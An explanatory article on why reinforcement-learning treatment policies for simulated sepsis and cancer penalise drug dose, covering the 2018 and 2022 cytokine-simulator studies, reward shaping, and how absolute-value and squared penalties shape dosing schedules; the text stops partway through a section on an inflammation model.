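# Penalising Dose in Learned Treatment Policies

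## Why would a treatment algorithm be penalised for treating?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. Medical researchers use it to produce treatment policies, which are rules that choose a treatment, such as a drug dose, based on a patient's current measurements. In some of this work the reward includes a dose penalty, so the program gains points when a simulated patient recovers and loses some for every unit of drug given. Researchers usually add the penalty because the program trains on a computer model of the patient that leaves out harms real drugs cause.

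### Learning to set a dose

Suppose a patient in intensive care has septic shock, in which the body's response to an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. The patient receives a drug through a vein to keep blood pressure up, and every four hours a doctor checks the chart and sets a new infusion rate. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) describes four hours as the established interval in reinforcement-learning research on sepsis.

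The state is what the doctor reads off the chart at that moment (blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory results, age, other illnesses). The action is the new rate. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, compare it to a clinical protocol, except that a policy can use more detail about the individual patient. For a small problem, the policy can be a table with one action for each state. For a larger one, it is usually a neural network that takes the measurements as input and outputs a dose.

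The program receives a reward, which is a single number, after each action. Two of the studies that Liu and colleagues review use the simplest design. One, on blood glucose targets in sepsis, gave +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died. The other, on the choice of medication, gave +15 for survival to hospital discharge, −15 for death and zero at every other step. Many designs add smaller rewards during treatment, for instance when a score of the patient's condition improves, because it is hard to tell from a single number at the end of a long illness which of the many doses helped.

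One run from the first dose to recovery or death is an episode. Training aims at the highest return, which is the sum of all the rewards in an episode with later ones counted less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number, at most 1, that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of +100 for a recovery at the eighteenth four-hour step, three days in, counts as about 84 at the first step. The same reward at the twelfth step counts as about 90, so discounting slightly favours a quicker recovery. Patients in the same state can respond differently to the same dose, so policies are compared by their expected return, which is an average over what might happen. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) defines a policy as optimal if no other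 policy has a higher expected return from any state.

Letting an untrained program learn by trial and error on real patients would expose them to risks that nobody could justify outside a formal trial, as Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) point out in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. Researchers can instead train the program on hospital records or on a simulator. Training on records, called offline reinforcement learning, lets the program learn from the doses doctors gave and what followed. A simulator is a computer model of the patient and the disease, in which the program can try any dose, lose thousands of simulated patients and start again. The program can even try treatments that no doctor has yet given, which Petersen, Yang and colleagues (2018) name as an advantage over records in *Precision medicine as a control problem*. But a simulated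 patient responds to a drug only through the mechanisms that the simulator's builders wrote into it.

### When extra drug costs nothing

Suppose that the reward for the patient above is +100 for survival, −100 for death and nothing else, and that the simulator represents the infection and the blood pressure but no side effects of the drug. At some step the simulated chance of survival is 80.0% with 2 units of the drug and 80.1% with 10 units. Leaving discounting aside, the expected rewards are:

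2 units: 0.800 × 100 − 0.200 × 100 = 60.0

10 units: 0.801 × 100 − 0.199 × 100 = 60.2

The larger dose scores higher, so the best policy under this reward gives five times as much drug to save one more patient in a thousand. A doctor would want to know what the extra eight units do to the heart or to the gut's blood supply, but the simulator doesn't model those effects. Where more drug makes no difference to survival, every dose scores the same. Nothing in the reward then favours the low dose, and chance in training may determine the dose the policy gives.

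The algorithm in this example learned correctly, but its reward is faulty because it omits things that matter to a patient. In *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) make the general point that a treatment plan has endpoints besides survival, including tolerability, ease of compliance, cost and quality of life.

Policies learned from hospital records have a milder form of the problem. If high doses killed some patients, those deaths are in the data, although they are hard to separate from the deaths of patients who received high doses because they were already the sickest. A simulator contains only the harms its builders included, knowingly or not. Some of these harms result from modelling the disease. For example, a model of the immune system can show what happens when a drug suppresses inflammation too far, because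 inflammation is part of the model. But its simulated outcomes can't include damage to an organ that the model leaves out.

### The general form of the penalty

The remedy is to put a price on the drug:

reward = outcome term − λ‖a‖₁

The outcome term is the existing reward for the patient's condition. The action a is the list of doses given at that step, and ‖a‖₁ is its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The penalty weight λ is the number of points subtracted for each unit of dose.

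Take an action with three drugs, a = (0.5, −0.8, 0.2). The signs mark direction: the first and third drugs boost a signalling molecule in the body, and the second blocks one. The L1 norm is

‖a‖₁ = |0.5| + |−0.8| + |0.2| = 1.5

and with λ = 1 the step costs 1.5 points. Giving no drug costs nothing. Adding the three numbers with their signs would have produced −0.1, and subtracting a negative number would have paid the program for treating, which is why the formula takes absolute values. For ordinary drugs, whose doses never fall below zero, the L1 norm is just the total dose. The total makes sense only if the drugs share a sensible scale. Otherwise a milligram of a potent drug costs the same as a milligram of a weak one.

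In the septic patient's case, a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 reverses the choice, because the 2-unit dose now scores 60.0 − 0.2 = 59.8 and the 10-unit dose 60.2 − 1.0 = 59.2. A further unit of drug is worth giving only if it raises the expected outcome reward by more than λ. The rewards for survival and death differ by 200 points here, so with λ = 0.1 each further unit must raise the chance of survival by more than 0.05 percentage points.

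The main risk of penalising dose is under-treatment, which means giving less treatment than the patient needs. Suppose a sicker patient's chance of survival rises from 60% without the drug to 80% with 10 units. The treatment adds 40 points to the expected reward, or 4 per unit. If λ were 5, the penalty would be 50 points, so giving nothing would score higher than giving a dose that saves one patient in five.

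Because the program pays the penalty at every step, the cost enters the return, and training weighs doses against one another across the whole episode. A large dose today can be the cheaper course if it spares the patient several days of smaller ones. This also marks the penalty off from L1 regularisation, a common machine-learning technique that shares little with it except the name. L1 regularisation adds up the absolute values of a neural network's internal weights and charges for the sum during training, in order to keep the network simple. It puts no price on drugs: a network with nearly all its weights at zero can still output the maximum dose at every step. The dose penalty applies to the doses, however simple or complicated the network that produces them. (An absolute-value penalty also leads to different schedules from a squared one, even though both discourage dosing.)

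### Two purposes

Petersen and colleagues, who used the penalty in training a policy for simulated sepsis, wrote that it promotes conservative actions, meaning actions that use less of the drug. They considered this clinically important because "real drugs incur additional side effects that are not captured in the model". The claim that the penalty reduces drug use needs different evidence from the claim that using less of the drug is clinically important.

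One can prefer less treatment in general without a theory of how it causes harm. If two policies save the same number of patients, most people would choose the one that uses less drug, if only because it is cheaper and easier on the patient. A very small λ is enough, since it only has to break ties and prevent extra dosing for trivial gains. A researcher can check whether the penalty worked by training one policy with it and one without, then comparing survival and total dose in the simulator.

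Using the penalty as a stand-in for missing harms means assuming that harm rises with total dose and that each unit does roughly λ points of harm. Either assumption may be false. A drug might be harmless up to some level and dangerous beyond it, or two drugs with the same number on the dose scale might differ tenfold in toxicity. The simulator cannot test these assumptions because it does not model the missing harms, so the evidence has to come from toxicity studies or from patients.

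If the simulator is improved to include side effects, they lower the outcome term directly, so a penalty meant to represent them would count the same harm twice and should be removed, or at least reduced. A preference for using less drug, other things being equal, would not change.

Some rewards keep these considerations in separate terms. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (Liu, 2026) uses a reward for its prescribing policy with components for treatment efficacy, control of resistant bacteria, cost and adverse effects, all on a common scale. Readers can then debate a drug's price and its toxicity separately. With a single λ, they cannot tell how much of the penalty reflects the drug's price and how much reflects its estimated harm.

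### How close such policies are to the bedside

Learned treatment policies are still mostly a research subject. In a November 2026 review, Frost and colleagues examined 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published since 2016. Forty-five tested their policies only against historical data, and two used a simulator. Three ran a prospective trial in people: one on insulin for type 2 diabetes, one on deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and one on a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. Only the insulin trial concerned drug dosing.

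Machine learning more broadly has gone further with insulin. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a randomised trial in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Over five days, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time when a system recommended insulin doses, compared with 73.6% when senior endocrinologists chose them. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the system was no worse. In oncology, *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* rates reinforcement learning as less mature than other kinds of machine learning and says its progress to the clinic depends partly on reliable simulators.

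AI of any kind is little used at the bedside in intensive care, where much of the dosing research takes place. The review *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* covered 1,263 studies, of which 25 reached clinical integration. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) found ten randomised trials, five of them of AI systems. Two of the ten reported fewer deaths, but one tested a model that predicts sepsis and the other an early-warning system, not a policy for setting doses.

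Good results on historical data are weak evidence that a policy would help. Frost and colleagues showed this with 30 virtual patients from a diabetes simulator that the US drug regulator has approved. They averaged the simulated records into four-hour blocks, as sepsis researchers commonly do, and trained policies on them. Every policy did worse in the simulator than the dosing it had learned from. The standard retrospective estimate had predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than these policies achieved. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the random timing of decisions in their simulator may have exaggerated the damage.

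That caution applies to one of the larger recent studies, OVISS, which used reinforcement learning to find when doctors should add vasopressin, a second blood-pressure drug, in septic shock. The data covered 14,453 patients from 232 US hospitals, according to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*. The learned rule recommended starting vasopressin earlier and more often than doctors had. Patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an odds ratio of 0.81, according to a comment on the study by the European intensive care society (ESICM, 2025). Those patients may have differed in other ways, and no randomised trial has yet established the best time to start. A dose penalty would discourage the earlier and more frequent use that the rule recommended.

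## How was the penalty used in simulated sepsis?

Petersen and colleagues trained their policy on a simulator of sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own tissues and organs while responding to an infection. They put its death rate at 28–50%, and about a million people in the United States develop it each year. Doctors fight the infection with antibiotics and support failing organs, but in 2018 no approved drug corrected the immune response itself.

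Drug developers had mostly targeted cytokines, the small proteins that cells use to intensify or dampen inflammation and to attract immune cells. Trials of these drugs had enrolled more than 30,000 patients, and none had succeeded. Most of the drugs acted on a single cytokine and were given once or for less than three days. Petersen and colleagues suspected that an effective treatment would have to act on several cytokines at once and adapt as the patient's condition changed. There are far too many possible schedules to test in clinical trials, so they searched for an effective one in a simulator.

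### The simulated patient

The simulator is the Innate Immune Response Agent-Based Model (IIRABM), which Gary An, one of the study's authors, first published in 2004. An agent-based model consists of many small units, here cells, that follow local rules. The course of the illness emerges from their interactions rather than from an equation for the patient as a whole.

The cells sit on a grid of 101 × 101 squares that represents the inner surface of the blood vessels. Each square holds one endothelial cell, the kind that lines a vessel, and may also hold immune cells, which move towards chemical signals. Each square also has levels of infection and tissue damage, and concentrations of 12 cytokines. When a cell responds to its surroundings, it resets the concentration of one or more cytokines on its square to a weighted sum of all the concentrations there. One cytokine can therefore raise or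 lower another, and a change in one spreads to the rest.

A run starts with a bacterial infection. Cells release cytokines, and the immune response attacks the bacteria but also harms tissue. The patient dies if total damage passes 80% of its maximum, a threshold that represents the limit of organ-support machines. The patient recovers if damage and infection, each as a percentage of its maximum, add up to less than 0.8%. Five parameters define a patient type: the size of the initial infection, how readily the microbe spreads, how toxic it is, how much the surroundings reinfect the patient, and how well the patient's cells recover. Outcomes also depend heavily on chance, so the same type of patient can recover in one run and die in another.

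The IIRABM reproduces the general course of sepsis, and simulated trials in it failed just as the real cytokine trials had. This is only modest evidence for the model, because a model in which no treatment ever worked would also have matched those trials. The IIRABM also leaves out blood pressure, breathing and other things a drug could harm.

### From measurements to doses

Treatment begins 12 simulated hours after infection, to allow for the time a patient takes to reach hospital and get a diagnosis. At each step the policy receives 21 numbers: the concentrations of the 12 cytokines and of two cytokine receptors, the counts of five cell types, the total damage and the total infection. Each is a sum over the whole grid, because a blood sample could provide only totals. The policy does not receive the five parameters, so it can distinguish types of patient only by how the measurements change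 over time. Petersen and colleagues equate 4,603 steps with 90 days, so each step is about 28 minutes.

The policy responds with 12 numbers, one for each cytokine, each between −1 and 1. A negative number inhibits the cytokine and a positive one augments it. If x is the level a cell would have set without treatment, and a is the action, the new level is:

x × 10^a, if a is negative (inhibition)

x + (10^a − 1), if a is positive (augmentation)

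At a = 0 both formulas give x, so nothing changes. For a cytokine that a cell would have set to 4 units, the possible results include these:

| Action a | Calculation | New level | Dose penalty at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 × 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 4 × 0.316 | 1.26 | 0.5 |
| 0 | no change | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 + 2.16 | 6.16 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 + 9 | 13 | 1 |

The penalty applies to the exponent a, not to the amount of cytokine added or removed. Raising a from 0 to 0.5 adds 2.16 units, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds another 6.84 for the same increase in penalty. For augmentation, the penalty per unit therefore falls as the dose grows. For inhibition it rises, since removing the first half of a cytokine incurs a penalty of 0.3 and removing 90% incurs a penalty of 1. The model does not convert a into milligrams of a real drug, so "dose" here means the strength of an intervention on this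 scale.

### The reward

With the values that Petersen and colleagues chose, the reward at each step is:

+250, if the patient recovers

−250, if the patient dies

100 × (damage before − damage after) − ‖a‖₁, otherwise

An episode that reaches 1,000 steps stops with no final reward. The factor of 100 is β, the weight on the change in damage. The last term is the dose penalty, with λ = 1. It subtracts at most 12 points from a step's reward, when all 12 actions are at full strength.

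The damage term gives the program feedback before the final outcome, which may be hundreds of steps away. The dose penalty substitutes for side effects, which the model does not include.

Petersen and colleagues chose the size of the penalty so that recovery or death would remain the main influence on the policy. They aimed for a damage term and a dose penalty each about a hundredth the size of the final reward, and found that β = 100 and λ = 1 typically gave values of around 1 per step. They compared the penalty at one step with a reward that comes once, although the penalty applies at every step. Side effects were the reason for including a penalty but didn't affect its size, so λ would have been 1 whether the drugs were nearly harmless or highly toxic.

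### Why the damage term should leave the best policy alone

Adding a reward to help a program learn can change what it learns. If the program earned points whenever damage fell and lost none when damage rose, it could keep earning points by repeatedly letting the patient get worse and then better. Petersen and colleagues avoided this with potential-based reward shaping, which deducts points when damage rises to cancel those earned when it falls.

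The method needs a potential, Φ(s), which is a number that depends only on the patient's state s. Petersen and colleagues used minus the total damage, so a healthier patient has a higher potential. On a move from state s to state s′ the program receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps the extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, nearly all cancel:

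(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential of the final state is set to zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on the patient's condition before the policy has given any dose. Every policy gets the same bonus, so adding it doesn't change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved a converse, that an added reward of any other form, apart from a simple rescaling, may make a worse policy score highest unless one knows more about the problem.

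For example, two patients might both start with damage at 0.30 of its maximum and recover in three steps, with β = 100 and no discounting. The first improves steadily, through 0.20 and 0.10 to 0, and earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 points. The second gets worse before improving, through 0.40 and 0.25 to 0, and earns −10 + 15 + 25 = 30 points. If the first patient received 3 units of drug at each step and the second received 1, the dose penalty would subtract 9 points from the first total and 3 from the second, and nothing later would restore them. The penalty depends on the action, so it doesn't cancel, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. This is intentional, because a penalty that left the best policy unchanged would be useless as a stand-in for side effects.

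The theorem's guarantee does not strictly cover the damage term as Petersen and colleagues used it either, because they discounted future rewards with γ = 0.99 but set γ = 1 inside the shaping term. They did this because, when the potential is negative, the correct formula can reward the program for a slight deterioration. If damage rises from 0.500 to 0.504, the formula gives 100 × (0.500 − 0.99 × 0.504), or about +0.1 points. With γ = 1, the same change subtracts 0.4 points, which is a clearer signal.

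*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) splits the shaping term in a way that makes the effect of this change easy to see:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

Petersen and colleagues kept the part in square brackets and dropped the rest. If damage is measured as a fraction of its maximum, dropping the rest amounts to subtracting 100 × 0.01 × damage from the program's reward at each step, which is at most 0.8 points. These deductions do not cancel over an episode, so they slightly favour policies that reduce damage early, even if they use more drug to do it.

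The reward also departs from potential-based shaping at the end of the episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the final potential has to be zero because no later step can take back what the program has already received. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same condition for episodes that end. Under this rule, when a patient died, the program would get back the points it had lost for the patient's remaining damage, about 80 on the same scale. The published reward has no damage term at that step, so a death lowers the total reward by that much more. Both departures favour keeping patients alive and healthy, which is a reasonable aim, but they mean that the dose penalty is not the only part of the reward that can change which policy is best.

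### Training on one patient type, testing on 500

The learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, trains two neural networks. The critic estimates the return that will follow if a patient in a given state receives a given set of doses. The actor is the policy, and training adjusts it towards doses that the critic rates higher. The dose penalty affects the policy through the critic. Strengthening one of the 12 actions by 0.1 immediately lowers the reward by 0.1 points, so the actor should make that change only where the critic estimates that later rewards will make up for the loss.

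Petersen and colleagues trained the policy for 3,500 episodes on a single patient type, which had 46% mortality without cytokine treatment. At first the doses were close to zero and some patients recovered on their own. Then episodes lengthened to the 1,000-step limit while deaths and recoveries became rare, so the policy was keeping patients alive without curing them. From about episode 1,000 it began to cure them, and the typical episode shortened to roughly 500 steps, or ten days.

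The dose penalty may have helped with that last improvement, because a patient who remains under treatment for 1,000 steps incurs a penalty at each one. But discounting and the small extra penalty for damage also favour early recovery, and the training curves don't show how much each of the three contributed.

During training, Petersen and colleagues saved policies that had cured 20 patients in a row, or a multiple of 20. They used this criterion, and judged the finished policy by mortality, because they cared mainly about whether patients lived. The amount of drug influenced what the program learned, but they didn't consider it when choosing which policies to save.

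On the patient type used for training, the policy reduced mortality to 0%. The harder test used 500 other types, 100 from each of five bands of untreated mortality between 1% and 99%, with 50 runs per type. Average mortality fell from 46.0% (the abstract says 49%) to 0.8%. Mortality fell to 0% in 460 types, fell by an average of 87% in another 39, and stayed the same in one.

During these tests, treatment continued until damage and infection together were below 0.02% or 1,000 steps had passed. That threshold was forty times stricter than the one for recovery in training. The patient then had to go at least 12 hours without treatment before the outcome counted. This procedure guards against mistaking a patient who depends on the drugs for one who has recovered, but it also tends to prolong treatment, and no penalty applied to the extra doses.

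The results are impressive for a policy trained on one type of patient, but all 500 types came from the same simulator. In a January 2020 poster, Petersen and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning results are sensitive to the model's parameter values, many of which are highly uncertain. They planned to look for policies that work under every plausible set of values.

### Fewer drugs and longer intervals

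Nobody could measure 21 quantities in a patient and adjust 12 drugs every half hour. Three researchers at the University of Vermont, two of whom had worked on the 2018 study, moved closer to what a hospital might manage and kept the dose penalty. They also removed the antibiotics from the earlier simulations to represent a new virus or a resistant microbe for which no drug exists.

Larie, An and Cockrell's first version, in *Preparing for the next COVID* (2022), was far from practical. Its policy adjusted 11 cytokines and related molecules, which they call mediators, every six minutes. In a severe infection that killed 85% of untreated patients, 448 of 500 treated patients recovered. The other 52 were still alive after 42 days but died as soon as treatment stopped, so Larie and colleagues counted them as deaths, for a mortality of 10.4%.

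Cockrell, Larie and An (2022), in *Preparing for the next pandemic*, then cut the list to six mediators for which approved drugs exist: tumour necrosis factor (TNF), interferon-gamma and interleukins 1, 4, 8 and 12. The policy chose a new set of actions every six hours. It received the levels of 11 mediators but not the total damage or infection, which no doctor could measure. Damage still counted in the reward, because the reward is needed only during training. At each decision before the end of an episode the reward was:

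damage before − damage after − Σ|aᵢ|

The sum Σ|aᵢ| over the six actions is the same L1 penalty with a weight of 1. Cockrell and colleagues say they used it to minimize intervention and because the simulation may not capture side effects. The weight of 1 has a different meaning than in 2018, because damage is now measured on a scale where a patient dies at 8,160. The policy gained up to 1,000 points for a recovery, with fewer for a slower one, and lost about 1,000 for a death.

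Without treatment, 61% of the patients in the training condition recovered within 21 days. With the learned policy 90 out of 100 did. Cockrell and colleagues counted patients as recovered if their damage was below 600 at that point, because patients below that level always went on to heal. They then applied the policy, without further training, to four conditions it had not met:

| Condition | Resilience | Microbe's spread | Microbe's toxicity | Initial infection | Recovered untreated | Recovered with policy |
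|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.08 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 61% | 90% |
| Test 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 25% | 81% |
| Test 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 16% | 56% |
| Test 3 | 0.08 | 2 | 1 | 23 | 19% | 52% |
| Test 4 | 0.12 | 2 | 1 | 28 | 37% | 83% |

The gains range from 33 to 56 percentage points. But nearly half the patients in tests 2 and 3 did not recover, so the policy generalised less completely than the 2018 policy, which could use more measurements, more drugs and antibiotics.

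### How much drug did the policies give?

The six-mediator policy acted on all six every six hours. It inhibited interleukins 1 and 8 throughout, augmented interleukins 4 and 12 and interferon-gamma almost throughout, and switched between inhibiting and augmenting TNF. It had essentially cleared the infection by about day six. Cockrell and colleagues thought some later adjustments were probably not needed for recovery, although they made it quicker. They also accepted that the whole policy might be more than patients need, and proposed looking for policies that use fewer drugs and treat less often.

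The policy with 11 mediators was more aggressive. Larie and colleagues report that it acted on all 11 and held three at or near maximum strength for the entire run. Two more went to maximum augmentation after the infection had cleared and stayed there. In *Learning sparse symbolic policies for sepsis treatment*, Pettit, Petersen and colleagues (2021) call the 2018 policy "dense", meaning that it uses every drug at every step. They produced sparser policies by another method.

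The way the 2022 studies translate actions into doses may be part of the explanation. According to both, any augmentation adds between 1 and 10 units to a mediator. In Larie and colleagues' formula, an action of 0.01 adds 1.09 units and an action of 1 adds 10. If the penalty applies to the action itself, as seems likely, it is almost zero for the first unit and about 1 point in total for the other nine. It would then give the policy little incentive to leave a mediator unchanged.

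None of this proves that the penalty failed, because a policy can use 12 drugs at every step in tiny amounts, and a policy trained without the penalty might have used far more. Comparing them would require the total dose under each policy, which the published results don't include. The 2018 preprint reports mortality, returns and episode lengths, and plots the actions on three of the 12 cytokines. The plots show moving averages of the signed values, so a policy that alternated between full inhibition and full augmentation would appear to be giving nothing. The total dose can't be worked out from the return either, because the return combines the dose penalty with the other rewards. Neither of the 2022 studies gives a total dose, though both plot individual actions.

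The more serious gap is that neither the 2018 preprint nor the two 2022 studies report an ablation, which would train the same policy with λ = 0 and change nothing else. The abstract of the 2019 journal version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Simulation as a Path Toward Precision Medicine*, mentions neither a total dose nor such a run. It compares the policy with antibiotics alone. That comparison shows what the cytokine treatment achieved in the simulator, but it can't show the penalty's effect, because patients on antibiotics alone received no cytokine drugs for a penalty to reduce.

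The published survival figures therefore reflect the effect of the whole reward. They show that a policy trained with this penalty can still save most simulated patients, so the penalty did not cause enough under-treatment to ruin the results. They don't show that it reduced the dose. Testing that would require training a policy without the penalty. If the unpenalised policy used the same amount of drug, the penalty did not reduce the dose. If it used more drug and saved no more patients, the penalty did what its designers wanted. If it used more drug and saved more patients, the penalty reduced survival. Larie and colleagues and Cockrell and colleagues have both published their training code, so the experiment could be run by deleting one term from the reward and training again.

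## What does an absolute-value penalty do that a squared one does not?

The sepsis policies were all trained with a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each action. Researchers who calculate drug schedules mathematically have often penalised the square instead. Unlike a squared penalty, an absolute-value penalty can make zero the best dose of a drug that would help a little. When a drug's benefit is proportional to its dose, the absolute-value penalty also leads to schedules that use either the maximum dose or none.

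### One drug and one decision

Suppose a doctor chooses a single dose a, which cannot be negative, and the drug's benefit is

benefit = ba − (c/2)a²

Here b is the benefit per unit of the first small amount of drug, and c is the rate at which the benefit of additional drug falls as the dose rises. At dose a, a little more drug adds b − ca per unit. Without a penalty, the best dose is b/c, where more drug stops helping.

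An absolute-value (L1) penalty subtracts λa. More drug is worth giving as long as it brings more than λ per unit, so the best dose is the one at which b − ca = λ:

L1 dose = (b − λ)/c, or 0 if b is less than λ

A squared penalty subtracts λa². The price of a little more drug is then 2λa per unit, which starts at zero and grows with the dose. Setting b − ca equal to 2λa gives

squared-penalty dose = b/(c + 2λ)

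With c = 1 and λ = 0.5, the best doses are:

| Initial benefit b | No penalty | L1 penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The L1 penalty lowers every dose by the same amount, here 0.5, and sets any dose smaller than that to zero. The squared penalty lowers every dose by the same proportion, here a half, so some of the weak drug always remains. In the first row, the drug adds at most 0.3 points per unit and the L1 penalty subtracts 0.5, so even a tiny dose lowers the score. Under the squared penalty, a dose of 0.01 adds nearly 0.003 points and the penalty subtracts only 0.00005. For strong drugs, the squared penalty reduces the dose more than the L1 penalty does.

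The two penalties differ more when a policy can spread treatment over many steps. For one dose of 1 unit, either penalty is 0.5 points. For ten doses of 0.1, the L1 penalty still totals 0.5 points, but the squared penalty totals only 0.05. The same is true of ten drugs at 0.1 each. A squared penalty therefore favours long courses of low doses and combinations of many drugs, even when there is no biological reason to prefer them.

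Moore (2018), in *How to mathematically optimize drug regimens using optimal control*, writes that researchers often chose a squared penalty because it makes the best schedule easier to compute, and recommends a linear penalty for drugs whose toxicity follows total exposure. *Optimal control of monomers and oligomers degradation in an Alzheimer's disease model* uses linear terms for the cost of therapy and squared terms for its side effects. The squared terms treat harm as rising faster than the dose, so one large dose counts as more harmful than the same amount split into two smaller doses.

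### When benefit is proportional to dose

If c is zero, each unit of drug helps as much as the last. The benefit minus the L1 penalty is then (b − λ)a, which is linear in the dose a, so the best dose is the maximum if b is greater than λ and zero if b is less than λ. If b equals λ, all doses score the same. Control engineers call a schedule that jumps between the two extremes bang-bang control.

Under the squared penalty, the best dose is b/(2λ), up to the maximum. With λ = 0.5 and a maximum of 1, raising b from 0.45 to 0.55 moves the best dose from 0.45 to 0.55. Under the absolute-value penalty, the same change moves it from 0 to 1.

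With no penalty, the best dose is already the maximum whenever b is above zero, so the penalty isn't the source of the extremes. *Optimal Control in Combination Therapy for Heterogeneous Cell Populations with Drug Synergies* makes the same point about a model of drug-treated cells, in which the best schedule with no toxicity cost gives a drug at full strength whenever it works. Olivier and Pouchol (2017), in *Combination of direct methods and homotopy in numerical optimal control*, proved a similar result for a simplified model of chemotherapy whose only goal was a small tumour at the end. In the best schedule, each of two drugs stays at zero until some moment and at its maximum from then on. An L1 penalty keeps this all-or-nothing form but raises the threshold that a drug's benefit must exceed from zero to λ.

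Some actions, like those in the sepsis simulator, can go in two directions. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) derives the best actions for this case from optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time at the lowest total penalty. If the effect is proportional to the action, an absolute-value penalty leaves three choices: full strength in one direction, full strength in the other, or no action. With no penalty, only the two extremes remain, and a squared penalty generally gives graded actions. *Singular extremals in L^1 optimal control problems* (2021) calls the periods when the action is exactly zero "zero arcs", and they are a distinctive feature of problems with an absolute-value (L1) penalty.

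The effect of many drugs levels off as the dose rises. Kidane, Motayed and Wang (2026), in *Optimal chemo-immunotherapy scheduling*, used a cancer model in which the effect of a dose u is proportional to u/(1 + u), and kept the drug penalty linear. If k is the benefit per unit of the first small amount, the benefit per unit of a small increase at dose u is k/(1 + u)². Setting this equal to the penalty per unit, λ, gives a best dose of √(k/λ) − 1, so the L1 penalty now produces graded doses between zero and the maximum. With λ = 1 and a maximum dose of 1, the policy gives nothing for k below 1, half the maximum for k = 2.25 and the full maximum for k of 4 or more.

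Kidane and colleagues then removed the penalties one at a time, an ablation missing from the sepsis studies. But they computed their schedules from known equations and did not train a policy. The task was to shrink a tumour to a fixed size. With both drugs penalised, treatment took about 4.9 days. Chemotherapy started near its maximum, tapered off and stopped, and immunotherapy averaged about 36% of its maximum. With only chemotherapy penalised, immunotherapy stayed at its maximum while chemotherapy still tapered. With neither drug penalised, chemotherapy ran at full strength until about day 3.4 and then stopped abruptly.

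An L1 penalty alone therefore doesn't imply bang-bang dosing. The benefit must also grow in proportion to the dose, or faster. Augmentation in the sepsis simulator may come close to the second case, because its effect rises more and more steeply with the action.

### Switching during an illness

In a real course of treatment b keeps changing, because the value of a dose depends on how ill the patient is and on what will happen later. Let p(t) be the gain in all later rewards from giving one more unit of drug at time t. For a drug whose effect is proportional to its dose, the L1 rule compares that gain with the price:

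switching function = λ − p(t)

The best dose is zero while the switching function is positive, because the drug's penalty outweighs its benefit, and the maximum while the function is negative. The dose jumps between the two each time the function crosses zero. *A tumor-immune model of chronic myeloid leukemia with optimal immunotherapeutic protocols* (2025) describes such a schedule clinically as on-off treatment, with a drug holiday whenever the dose is zero.

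Sometimes the switching function reaches zero and stays there. Suppose a full dose would raise a signalling molecule until the next unit of drug brought less benefit than its penalty, while giving no drug would let the molecule fall until the next unit brought more. The best course is then an intermediate dose that keeps benefit and penalty equal. Such a period is called a singular arc. The sign of the switching function cannot determine the dose during the arc, so mathematicians derive it from the requirement that the function stay at zero. A schedule can thus consist of full doses, then a singular arc, then no treatment.

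### Both penalties in a model of inflammation

Bara, Djouadi and colleagues (2016), in *Immune Therapeutic Strategies Using Optimal Controls with L^1 and L^2 Type Objectives*, compared the two forms in a model of severe infection. (L2 here means that the terms are squared.) Their model is far simpler than the IIRABM. It tracks four quantities: the infection P, the inflammatory mediators N, the tissue damage D and the anti-inflammatory mediators C. One drug, u_p, boosts inflammation, and the other, u_a, dampens it:

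dN/dt = sR/(m + R) − μN + u_p

dC/dt = s₀ + kG/(1 + G) − νC + u_a

The left-hand sides are rates of change. R is the stimulus from infection, inflammation and damage, and G is the stimulus from inflammation and damage. The anti-inflammatory mediators weaken both. The terms μN and νC are the body's natural clearance, s₀ is a constant background supply, and the remaining letters are fixed constants. Each drug adds to its mediator in proportion to the dose, which is the condition for bang-bang dosing. The model leaves out how the body absorbs and eliminates drugs.

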